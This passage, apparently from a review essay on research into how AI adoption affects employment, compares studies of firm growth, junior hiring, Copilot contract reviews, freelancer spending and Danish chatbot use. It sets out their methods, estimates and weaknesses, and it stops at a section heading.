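In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) looked for both effects at once. They studied listed US companies from 2014 to 2023, using online professional profiles collected by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. They used a language model to search the profiles of people who build AI systems for their employers, and extracted more than a million descriptions of what the AI was for.

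The researchers then compared these descriptions with about 20,000 work tasks listed by the US Department of Labor. One JPMorgan Chase employee, for example, described building models to forecast risk and fraud in lending. The closest task was preparing reports on the risk of extending credit, which is part of a credit analyst's job. A task counts as exposed to an AI application if the similarity between their descriptions is in the top 5% of all pairs.

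Companies started to need less of the work that AI could do. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the skills it requires took up about 2% less of the company's job advertisements over the next five years, relative to other tasks in the same occupation.

Hampole and colleagues measure both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI and how far that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. They expect average exposure to reduce employment and concentration to increase it, because workers can shift their time to the tasks AI doesn't do. If AI files a manager's expense reports, for example, the manager has more time for other work and may become more valuable. But if a chatbot can handle a little of every customer service task, the worker has no other task to switch to.

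They also estimate how AI affects the growth of the whole company. Their instrument is similar to that of Babina and colleagues, and they illustrate it with two banks in the same line of business. BNY Mellon has mostly hired from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, and State Street from universities in New England. If New England's universities produce more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for State Street to adopt than for BNY Mellon.

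With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raises a company's sales by 9.7 log points over five years and its employment by 6.8. Without it, the estimates are 5.6 and 4.0. The estimates fell only slightly when the researchers excluded the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 companies that employed the most, and all high-tech industries, so these groups don't explain the result. But any flaw in using past hiring ties as an instrument would affect both this study and the earlier one.

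Hampole and colleagues find a gain in total factor productivity of 7.5 log points. The earlier study's estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error allows for a gain of almost 7 log points, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The new estimate also comes from fewer than half as many observations as the employment estimate. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI raised productivity in these years.

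The offset is easiest to see in a single occupation. Take one whose average exposure, concentration of exposure and employer's use of AI are all one standard deviation higher than elsewhere. The effects on its employment over five years, in log points, are:

−15.6 (average exposure) + 9.1 (concentration) + 19.8 (the employer's AI use) = +13.3

Employment in the occupation would fall by 6.5 log points without the employer's growth, but that growth is enough to make it rise, even though AI has taken over part of the work. The 19.8 figure is much larger than the company-wide 6.8 partly because only the company-wide figure includes the losses from exposed tasks.

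Few real occupations have this combination. Hampole and colleagues also applied their estimates to the actual exposure of each occupational group. The table gives the effects over five years in percentage points, relative to average employment growth. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Occupational group | Average exposure | Concentration | Employers' AI use | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
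| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

Exposure to AI removes about 98 of every 1,000 business and financial jobs. Workers' ability to switch to other tasks restores 59, and faster growth at their employers restores 17, for a net loss of about 22. AI does little of the work of cooks and waiters, but they lose jobs because their employers rarely use AI and so grow more slowly than companies that do.

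All of these figures are relative. A positive number for average exposure means only that an occupation is less exposed than average, and the table leaves out any growth that AI brought equally to all occupations. The company growth column may therefore understate how many jobs growth restored.

The study also leaves out computer and mathematical occupations, because so many of the people in them build or maintain AI. Much of the worry about generative AI now concerns those jobs, and the data end too early to capture most of its effects.

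### Firms that pay for generative AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) provides the main evidence that firms using AI have grown faster since generative AI arrived. The paper matches spending records from Ramp, an expense management company, to Revelio's monthly workforce data for 21,559 US firms between January 2021 and February 2026. The authors work for the companies that supplied the data, Kharazian and Stevens for Ramp and Simon for Revelio.

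They date a firm's adoption of AI from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 a month on AI services. This excludes firms where an employee only tries a tool once. They then rank the 5,633 adopters by spending per employee in those three months. The top third, or heavy spenders, averaged about $34 per employee per month, and the rest averaged about $3.

Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders had 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms, and 12.0% more entry-level staff. Light spenders showed no significant change in either. Heavy spenders also added staff in jobs that people often expect AI to replace, including sales (10.3%), engineering (7.3%) and customer service (6.3%).

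The 10.2% is an average gap over the period, and the gap grew steadily:

| Months after adoption | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff at heavy spenders (log points) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 27.7 | 45.2 |

By month 24 the gap is about 57%, though few firms had used AI for that long and the estimate is imprecise. The average gap is much lower because many firms adopted AI recently and contribute data only from their first months of use.

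*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026), a newsletter that accompanied the paper, proposes the explanation that AI lowers fixed costs. A small firm without engineers or a finance team can use AI to build software or analyze its accounts, and so take on business it couldn't afford before. This explanation resembles the argument about cheaper product development, but the paper doesn't test it and calls the mechanism "unresolved".

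The main difficulty is that adopters were different before they bought any AI:

| | Never adopted | All adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff | 104 | 144 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Share with venture capital backing | 9.5% | 34.0% |

Heavy spenders were growing faster still, at a median of 8.9%, but they were small, with an average of 27 staff.

Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters mainly with firms that adopted later. For example, they compare a heavy spender that began paying for AI in January 2024 with future heavy spenders that had not yet started. This should remove the effect of traits these firms share, such as a taste for new technology. They also control for sector. When they compare heavy spenders with firms that never adopted, the gap in staff rises to 12.6%, but they give this estimate less weight because the two groups were already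 following different trends.

To check the main comparison, the researchers tested whether staff numbers at adopters and later adopters differed significantly in each of 11 months before adoption. They found no significant differences among light spenders, but found them in three of the 11 months among heavy spenders. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one test in 20. Three isn't conclusive, because results for neighbouring months tend to move together, but the comparison is weakest for heavy spenders, the group that produces the headline result.

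Comparing early with late adopters also can't rule out a common cause such as new funding, which often leads a start-up to buy AI and hire within months. The study doesn't control for funding, and this is a serious concern because firms spent so little on AI relative to the cost of the added staff. An average heavy spender initially paid about $900 a month for AI, or $11,000 a year. Its 10.2% gain in staff amounts to nearly three people, who would cost around $340,000 a year at the average salary for such firms. It seems more likely that many of these firms were about to expand anyway, although cheap software can be very valuable and spending on AI rose later.

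The result is strongest in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. Heavy spenders there had 13.4% more staff, with no sign that they were already growing faster in the months before adoption. The gain was not statistically significant in any other sector. This fits the idea that AI helps most where it makes a firm's main product cheaper to build. However, the spending data include computing power and access to AI models through software, which firms buy to build their own AI products. Some of these "users" are probably AI companies, whose growth is weak evidence of how adopting AI affects an ordinary business.

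Multiplying the number of firms in each group by their average size also suggests that heavy spenders employed only about 5% of the staff at adopting firms. The other 95% worked at firms where the study found no significant change. That makes it hard to justify the paper's advice that young people choosing between similar employers should pick the one using AI.

Staff numbers also exclude people who work for a firm without being employed by it. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens used Ramp's data to study firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT came out. These firms later adopted AI more intensively and cut their spending on freelancers, adding about three cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut. A firm that replaced its freelance writers with AI and hired one salesperson would count as growing in the larger study, even if it paid for less human work overall.

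## The case that firms using generative AI hire fewer people, especially juniors

A firm that needs less labour can stop replacing staff who leave instead of dismissing anyone. If generative AI lets firms do the same work with fewer people, hiring should fall before layoffs rise, and much of the loss should fall on people looking for a first job. Several studies of Danish and American firms have found roughly this pattern. Their evidence is stronger for junior hiring than for total staff, and none measures the size of the change precisely.

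Even before generative AI, there was some sign that AI reduced hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors used US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 to identify workplaces with many tasks that AI could do. Workplaces with more of these tasks cut their hiring for non-AI jobs. But the effects on whole occupations and industries were too small to detect, as Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) note in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*.

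Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI grew faster over nearly the same years. The two findings may be compatible because Babina's team counted the staff who work on AI, whereas Acemoglu's team measured whether AI could do the workplace's tasks. A call centre, for example, can be highly exposed to AI without employing any AI specialists.

### Danish firms fall behind their own trend

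To study generative AI, researchers need to know which firms adopted it early, because employment takes years to adjust. Few countries have that information. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, dropped the AI questions from its survey of firms in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used the Danish answers in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. They matched the answers to a register of every wage payment in the country to get each firm's monthly employment.

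The three economists work at Denmark's central bank. Their June 2026 slides, *Prompting Change*, describe a sample of about 4,000 firms with some 800,000 workers. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, mostly because firms started using it to generate text and code. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

Bonin and colleagues use each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate the path it was on, then measure how far it departs from that path. They do this because adopters were larger than other firms from the start and employed more educated people, so comparing the two groups' staff numbers would reveal little. For example, a firm that had 50 staff at the end of 2022 and was growing by 4% a year would be on a path to 56 by the end of 2025. If it has only 53, it is about 6% below its path, even though it has grown. If firms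 in the same industry that don't use AI are 2% below their own paths, the gap is about 4 percentage points.

Measured this way, adopters were 6% below trend relative to non-adopters after two years, and 11% below by late 2025. The gap comes entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one).

| 2023 adopters | Employment relative to trend |
|---|---|
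| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | about −15% |
| Larger adopters, late 2025 | no significant change |
| Adopters' staff in AI-exposed occupations | −25% |
| Adopters' staff in other occupations | −7% |

The gap opened because adopters hired less, not because more people left. The number of staff who had been at the firm for less than two years fell about 28 log points (24%) below trend, and the average age of the workforce rose. The shortfall was largest among young workers with university degrees. Larger adopters kept their total staff on trend but shifted employment from occupations exposed to AI to others, so AI may have affected them too.

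Bonin and colleagues also found that the fastest-growing small adopters grew about as quickly as the fastest-growing small non-adopters. The difference between the two groups appears around the median and below. This may help explain why Kharazian and colleagues found the opposite for small American firms that spend heavily on AI. Many of those firms had venture capital and were expanding quickly, whereas the Danish survey covers ordinary businesses, many of which have little reason to grow.

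The Danish team thinks a firm's AI use and its employment probably both follow from a broader strategy, so they don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. For example, a manager who decides to hold down costs might both freeze hiring and subscribe to a chatbot.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers fitted each firm's trend to 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. A firm that grew unusually fast in those years would probably have slowed down anyway. If such firms were also more likely to adopt AI, their return to normal growth would look like an effect of AI. Adopters and non-adopters stayed equally close to their trends before 2023, but this offers limited reassurance because the trends come from those same two years.

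If adopters were only slowing down after a boom, there is no obvious reason why their employment should fall 25% below trend in the jobs AI can do and only 7% in the others. The 7% drop also needs explaining, since AI does much less of that work. Perhaps a firm with fewer analysts needs fewer people to support them, or perhaps adopters were slowing down for some other reason.

The size of the estimate also depends on the method. In the June slides, the shortfall after two years was 8% instead of 6%. It rose to about 14% when the team gave more weight to the non-adopters that most resembled adopters in size, wage bill, hours and pay. The slides show a similar pattern when large firms are given more weight, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that large adopters stayed on trend. Employment fell in every version, though the same analysis using annual company accounts is too imprecise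 to detect a fall of this size.

At the release of the working paper, the central bank's governor, Signe Krogstrup, said, "The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark" (Xinhua, *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI*, 2026). The paper supports her statement if it means that firms using AI now hire differently, but it doesn't show that they would have hired more without AI.

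### A natural experiment in software contracts

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Lindsey Raymond and Eleanor Dillon use the dates of contract reviews as an instrumental variable to estimate a causal effect.

They studied 5,414 firms in the Americas and Europe that already stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where Dillon works. These are mostly large, established companies, with an average age of 47 years and an average of about 8,300 employees. Together they employ 38% of programmers in the US. GitHub launched the business version of Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers, in January 2023, and by mid-2025, 62% of the firms had bought it.

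At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a tool like Copilot before programmers can install it, and getting them together takes time. They already meet about once a year to review the firm's contract with GitHub, which is a convenient time to consider Copilot. Firms had set the dates of these reviews before Copilot existed. A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore adopt Copilot more easily than a similar firm that had to wait until November.

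The review dates affected adoption. Among firms without Copilot, about 4% bought it in each of the months leading up to a review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. The rate did not rise beforehand, as it would have if firms had timed their purchases around the review. Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates and shares of programmers before the launch. But the firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had originally signed up the biggest customers early in the year.

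Raymond and Dillon compare firms that have had their review with firms still waiting for one. Twelve months after a review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff (such as software, data and security engineers) each month than firms still waiting. This gap understates the effect of using Copilot, because most firms didn't buy it as a result of the review. Some had already bought it, and others still hadn't a year later.

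The Wald ratio corrects for this, as in the example of the vendor's lottery. Here it divides the gap in hiring after a review by the increase in the share of firms with Copilot. The researchers calculate it from both quarterly and monthly data.

| One year after a contract review | Quarterly data | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in technical hiring (log points) | −7.3 | −7.9 |
| Increase in share of firms with Copilot | 0.215 | 0.193 |
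| Wald ratio (log points) | −34.0 | −40.9 |
| Wald ratio as a percentage | −29% | −34% |

The study's headline figure, a 29% fall in hiring, comes from the quarterly column: −7.3 ÷ 0.215 = −34.0 log points, and *e*^(−0.340) − 1 is −29%. Dividing the rounded figures in the paper's introduction, a 7.6% fall in hiring and a 20-point rise in adoption, gives 38% instead. That calculation uses the monthly hiring figure and divides percentages, but the method requires logarithms.

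The 29% figure applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, about 22 in every 100, which economists call compliers. It doesn't apply to firms keen enough to buy Copilot without a review, or to firms that turned it down. The keen firms might have cut hiring by less, if Copilot helped them take on more projects, or by more, if they reorganized their teams around it.

The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring at all is somewhat better, because the monthly gap is statistically significant after 11 and 12 months, though not before. It is therefore fairly likely that Copilot reduced technical hiring at these firms, but the 29% figure is only a rough estimate of the reduction.

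### Fewer hires, but no detectable change in staff

Raymond and Dillon found no significant change in departures or in total technical staff. This is compatible with the fall in hiring, because a year was too short for the effect on headcount to show. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 over a year, which is about 2% of the technical staff. The estimated fall in technical staff is 1.6%, which is close to that figure but too small to distinguish from zero.

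Firms also advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs, though this estimate is only borderline significant. Their advertisements stayed up about as long as before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people. If they had instead been struggling to find people with the right AI skills, each job should have taken longer to fill.

The main threat to the result is that a contract review could reduce hiring for reasons unrelated to Copilot. For example, a company might review its software spending and its recruitment plans in the same month. The researchers tested this with reviews that took place before Copilot's launch and found no effect on hiring. They also found no fall in accountant hiring, which a general freeze on office jobs should have reduced. Allowing firms of different sizes and industries to follow different trends barely changed the estimates.

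The test with earlier reviews is less convincing than the result for accountants or the finding that hiring fell in some technical jobs and not in others. It follows firms for only two quarters after a review, while the fall in hiring after Copilot's launch mostly appeared in the third and fourth quarters, so it could have missed a slow effect of reviews on hiring.

### Which programmers firms stopped hiring

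Raymond and Dillon estimated how much coding each job involved to find out which jobs were most affected. They gave an AI model people's LinkedIn descriptions of their own jobs, without the job titles, and asked it what share of the work was writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. The average was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers and 33% for data engineers, but only 7% for systems engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and physical products.

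Firms did not cut hiring most in the jobs with the most coding, and they did not cut junior hiring across the board. They cut junior hiring in the jobs with the most coding. These are the Wald estimates for quarterly hiring one year after a review:

| Type of worker | Change in hiring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
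| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals overlap so much that the table alone can't show that juniors fared worse. A comparison of all eight technical jobs provides better evidence. After a review, junior hiring in the four jobs with the most coding fell by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four, a highly significant difference. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such difference. The researchers estimate that adoption reduced the share of junior technical hires going into the four coding-heavy jobs from 72% before Copilot to 52%.

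A firm that needs a fixed amount of code needs fewer juniors when each one writes more, so AI can reduce junior hiring even though experiments have generally found that beginners gain the most from AI assistance. Senior engineers can also use Copilot to write the code they used to give to juniors. Junior work is easier to separate from the rest of a project, since it often consists of well-defined pieces of code that somebody else will check. Experienced engineers write code as part of designing the system and taking responsibility for it, which Copilot didn't do.

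Firms also became more selective in hiring experienced software engineers. New recruits to these positions had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while internal appointments held steady. The education data are incomplete, with the degree year missing for about half of all positions, so the changes in recruits' backgrounds are less certain than the fall in junior hiring.

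Technical hiring at the sample firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55 people a quarter to 39. The match with the headline estimate is a coincidence. Raymond and Dillon calculate how much of the fall Copilot could explain. The share is about 19% if Copilot affected hiring only at the compliers, and 51% if every firm that bought it cut hiring as sharply as the compliers did. Even at the higher figure, about half of the fall would be due to other causes, such as rising interest rates and a correction after overhiring during the pandemic.

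The study doesn't show whether managers hired less because Copilot had already saved work or because they expected it to. It also covers a period, ending in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Newer systems carry out whole programming tasks by themselves, so they might replace more junior work, or start to replace senior work too.

### Junior jobs outside programming

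Hosseini and Lichtinger studied junior employment in general, using the online résumés of about 66 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched for advertisements by keyword, then had a language model check whether each was for such a job. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one. These firms make up under 4% of those in the data but account for about 16% of employment.

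Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters had moved in parallel since 2015. At the start of 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the non-adopters. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing at its earlier pace. As in the other studies, the decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer juniors. Juniors at the adopters also became less likely to leave, but this offset only part of the drop in hiring.

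The fall started only weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many of the firms that count as adopters didn't advertise for an integrator until a year or two later. AI is unlikely to have taken over much work at these firms by the first quarter of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If so, and if AI proves less useful than they expected, some of the lost junior jobs could come back. But the slump in technology hiring began at about the same time and is an obvious alternative explanation.

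To address this, the researchers compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter and still found a fall of about 9%. They also allowed junior employment to follow a different trend in each industry. When they lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advertisement, they found no unusual movement in junior employment in the two years before it. The decline began about two quarters after the advertisement and reached 8% after two years.

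The analysis by date is the most persuasive of these, because it doesn't depend on what happened in early 2023. Comparing juniors with seniors is less helpful, because firms often cut junior hiring first when business is bad, so a slump could produce the same result without any AI. However, junior employment at adopters also fell by about 7% more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, which a slump would not necessarily cause. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs.

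The integrator measure misses firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to set it up, so the estimated fall is probably too small. The firms it does identify are fairly large, and in Denmark large adopters didn't shrink. This is compatible with the American result, because the American adopters were losing juniors while adding seniors, and the large Danish adopters were also changing the mix of their staff.

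Payroll data show a similar split between younger and older workers across the wider US economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The 19% gap is between occupations, so it doesn't establish that the losses occurred at the firms using AI, but it is what one would expect if many firms behaved like those in the Copilot study.

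### Spending less on freelancers

Freelancers are easier to cut than junior staff because a firm can just stop giving them work. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens estimates that the firms that relied most on freelancers spent three cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. The estimate is based on firms' payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

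The estimate of three cents in AI spending for each dollar cut from freelancers is shaky. Among firms that relied moderately on freelancers, the estimate is 30 cents. Even for the firms that relied on them most, the paper's figures don't quite agree. The share of their spending that went to freelancers fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant firms, and the share that went to AI rose by 0.8 points, which is closer to five cents per dollar. Neither the three-cent nor the five-cent figure includes payments to other AI companies or the time of employees who now do the work with AI.

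Part of the fall in freelance spending might have happened without AI. The study includes only firms that paid freelancers in early 2022 and sorts them by how much they spent then. Some of the heaviest spenders must have been in the middle of an unusually large project, and their spending would have dropped when it ended. Stevens notes that these firms had spent even more at the end of 2021, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The results are consistent with firms replacing freelancers with AI, but they are weaker evidence of that than the contract reviews are of a fall in junior hiring.

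### Fewer juniors or more seniors?

The junior share of a firm's staff can fall because the firm loses juniors or because it adds seniors. Similarly, the share of less educated staff at the Taiwanese firms Yang studied could fall without anyone losing a job.

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They used the advertisements to identify companies that use generative AI, then looked at those companies' foreign affiliates (businesses they own abroad). An affiliate in Poland probably has little influence over whether its American parent adopts AI, so local business conditions are less likely to explain both the adoption and the hiring. They also used an instrumental variable.

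After a parent company adopted AI, the junior share of employment at its affiliates fell relative to similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because senior employment grew rather than because junior employment fell. Senior jobs shifted towards the occupations most exposed to AI. Junior jobs appear to have shifted away from them, though the estimates are less clear. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found some evidence that total employment rose modestly, which one would not expect from the Danish results.

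This is the best reason to doubt that AI adoption generally reduces the number of junior jobs. It doesn't overturn the Copilot study, which measured new hires, not the number of people employed. When a firm hires fewer junior programmers, its junior workforce can take years to shrink noticeably, especially if fewer juniors leave. Promotions may also complicate the comparison, since promoting a junior adds to senior employment without a new hire. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that promotions at adopters increased only slightly, so they are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

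## The case that AI has so far changed little at most firms

A firm can use AI every day without changing much about how it works. Staff who summarize documents with a chatbot may save some time, but rarely enough to replace a colleague. Some economists argue that many firms use AI but few use it intensively, that firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, and that the average effect on headcount is still close to zero.

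A survey of executives, an analysis of European firms and a Danish study of workers and their workplaces all support the view that AI has so far changed little at most firms. The Danish study is by far the most informative, because it could have detected a fairly small change in employment.

### Many users, light use

Two-thirds of firms told the European Central Bank (ECB) that their employees use AI, but only about a quarter said they invest in it, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). The ECB's economists attribute the gap to easily available online tools, which even very small firms can use without spending much. In a separate ECB survey of workers, 44% used AI at least once a week but only about 18% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

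*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that American firms often confine AI to three or fewer tasks. About 66% of the firms that use AI do so to help staff with their tasks, and only 2% report cutting employment.

If 44 of a firm's 100 employees use AI and each saves an hour in a 40-hour week, the firm gains 44 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. But the time is spread over 44 people, so it doesn't eliminate any one person's job. The firm could leave one vacancy unfilled, which would reduce its workforce by 1%, or let people spend the hour on something else.

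### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent each country's firms. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Yotzov and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that "over 80%" reported no impact on either. The two figures are compatible, because if 90% of executives see no effect on employment and 90% see none on productivity, the share who see no effect on either could be as low as 80%.

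The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. Their average forecast, Yotzov and colleagues report, is that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are consistent, because a firm that sells 0.8% more while each worker produces 1.4% more needs about 0.6% fewer workers. At a firm with 1,000 employees, the predicted cut is seven jobs over three years, which the firm could easily make without layoffs. Employees instead expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

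Executives know their firms' plans, but they can only estimate AI's past effect on employment, because nobody observes what employment would have been without AI. A firm with 200 staff might usually hire 30 people a year and hire 28 after adopting AI. Its finance director could reasonably report no effect, since hiring varies by more than that from year to year. If every firm were like this one, nearly all executives would report no effect even though employment was 1% lower than it would have been without AI.

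An executive may also credit AI with cuts that the firm would have made regardless. The survey is therefore good evidence that few firms have seen large changes they attribute to AI, but much weaker evidence against the gradual slowdown in hiring that the studies of junior jobs found.

### A productivity gain in Europe without job losses

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the US. It combined company accounts with an annual European Investment Bank survey that asks firms whether they use big data analytics and AI. By this fairly broad measure, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49.

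To deal with selection, the researchers used AI adoption by similar US firms as an instrumental variable. They matched each European firm to US firms in the same sector and size group with similar innovation, investment, management practices and use of outside finance, then used the US firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt AI.

For example, if 60% of the American firms that resemble a German toolmaker use AI, but only 20% of those that resemble an Italian furniture maker do, the toolmaker has higher predicted adoption. The toolmaker's luck, such as winning a big contract, can't have caused the American firms to adopt AI.

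In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raises labour productivity by 4%, with no adverse effect on employment in the short run. Workers at the adopting firms also earn higher wages. The productivity gains are concentrated in medium and large firms, and the paper stresses that firms also need to invest in software, data or training to get the full benefit.

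The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or software. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, a 4% rise in output per worker requires about 12% more capital per worker. Few firms would need that much just to give their staff a chatbot, so the adopters were probably making other large investments too. The 4% gain may therefore reflect a broader modernization that included AI.

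The instrument would fail if the traits used to match firms also affected growth directly. The matching pairs innovative, well-managed European firms with similar American ones, which are more likely to use AI. But good management can raise productivity and employment without AI. Controls for country, sector, year and finances remove some of this problem, but perhaps not all of it.

A shock that hits similar firms on both continents would cause the same problem. If worldwide demand for machine tools rises, American toolmakers may have more money for AI while German toolmakers hire more people. Competition could bias the result in the other direction, since American firms that become more efficient with AI might take customers from European rivals, which would then employ fewer people.

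The small number of American firms is another weakness. Dividing the 800 evenly into 20 groups, for instance, would put 40 firms in each, and each group's adoption rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Errors that large make the instrument noisy and the resulting estimates imprecise.

Statistical uncertainty matters more for the employment result than for the productivity result. The abstract gives the size of the productivity gain but reports only "no adverse effects" on employment. That phrase could describe an estimate very close to zero, or one so uncertain that the study could have missed a substantial job loss.

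### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Their March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, has the same main finding but rules out only effects larger than 2%.

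The surveys cover 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff and teachers. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to each survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. Only about 22% gave complete answers, but the researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part and found that people who were harder to persuade gave similar answers.

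By late 2024, about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and only 6% prohibited it. Many people used them without any encouragement, though seldom every day:

| What the employer does | Workers who have used a chatbot at work | Workers who use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

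Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two groups are unusually similar, since firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded traits explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. Managers could still have chosen their policy for reasons that also affect hiring, but there is less sign of this than in most studies of AI adoption.

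Through December 2024, total hours at the two groups of workplaces changed by the same amount, to within 2%. The researchers also found no difference in the share of early-career workers and can rule out one larger than a third of a percentage point. Monthly rates of job creation and destruction didn't change either, to within 0.5% of employment. That last limit is fairly loose, because a hiring shortfall of 0.5% of employment every month would add up to 6% in a year.

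Early-career employment fell in several of the Danish occupations, as it did in the US, but Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use could explain less than a quarter of the fall. Their estimates allow a decline of at most 0.33 percentage points in the early-career share of employment at these workplaces, which made up 43% of the total. That would lower the overall share by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 percentage points, while the actual fall was about 0.6 points.

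AI could still be a cause of the rest. If firms in both groups cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, the comparison would not show that effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention anticipatory hiring freezes as a possible explanation, alongside changes in the wider economy.

### Saved time but unchanged pay

Workers who later used chatbots already earned more than similar non-users before ChatGPT's release. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% for other users. It didn't widen afterward, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect on users' earnings of more than 2%. They found no gains even among daily users, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, or workers in occupations where pay is flexible. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

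The main change in the official records was that chatbot users switched occupations more often. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed Danes, but too few users switched to raise the average. People often change occupation to get a raise, so this isn't strong evidence that chatbots helped them. A comparison with non-users who also switched would be more informative.

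Most users (85%) spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking a chatbot's output or working out whether a pupil wrote their own homework. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with about 17% at those that did.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers are adapting to AI by reorganizing work, and compare this with the adoption of earlier technologies such as computers. Firms spend heavily on training and new procedures at first, so measured gains are small until the reorganization starts to produce results. This would explain the results so far, but they would also be expected if AI's benefits were modest and stayed that way. Data from the first two years aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

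### A precise zero and an uninformative one

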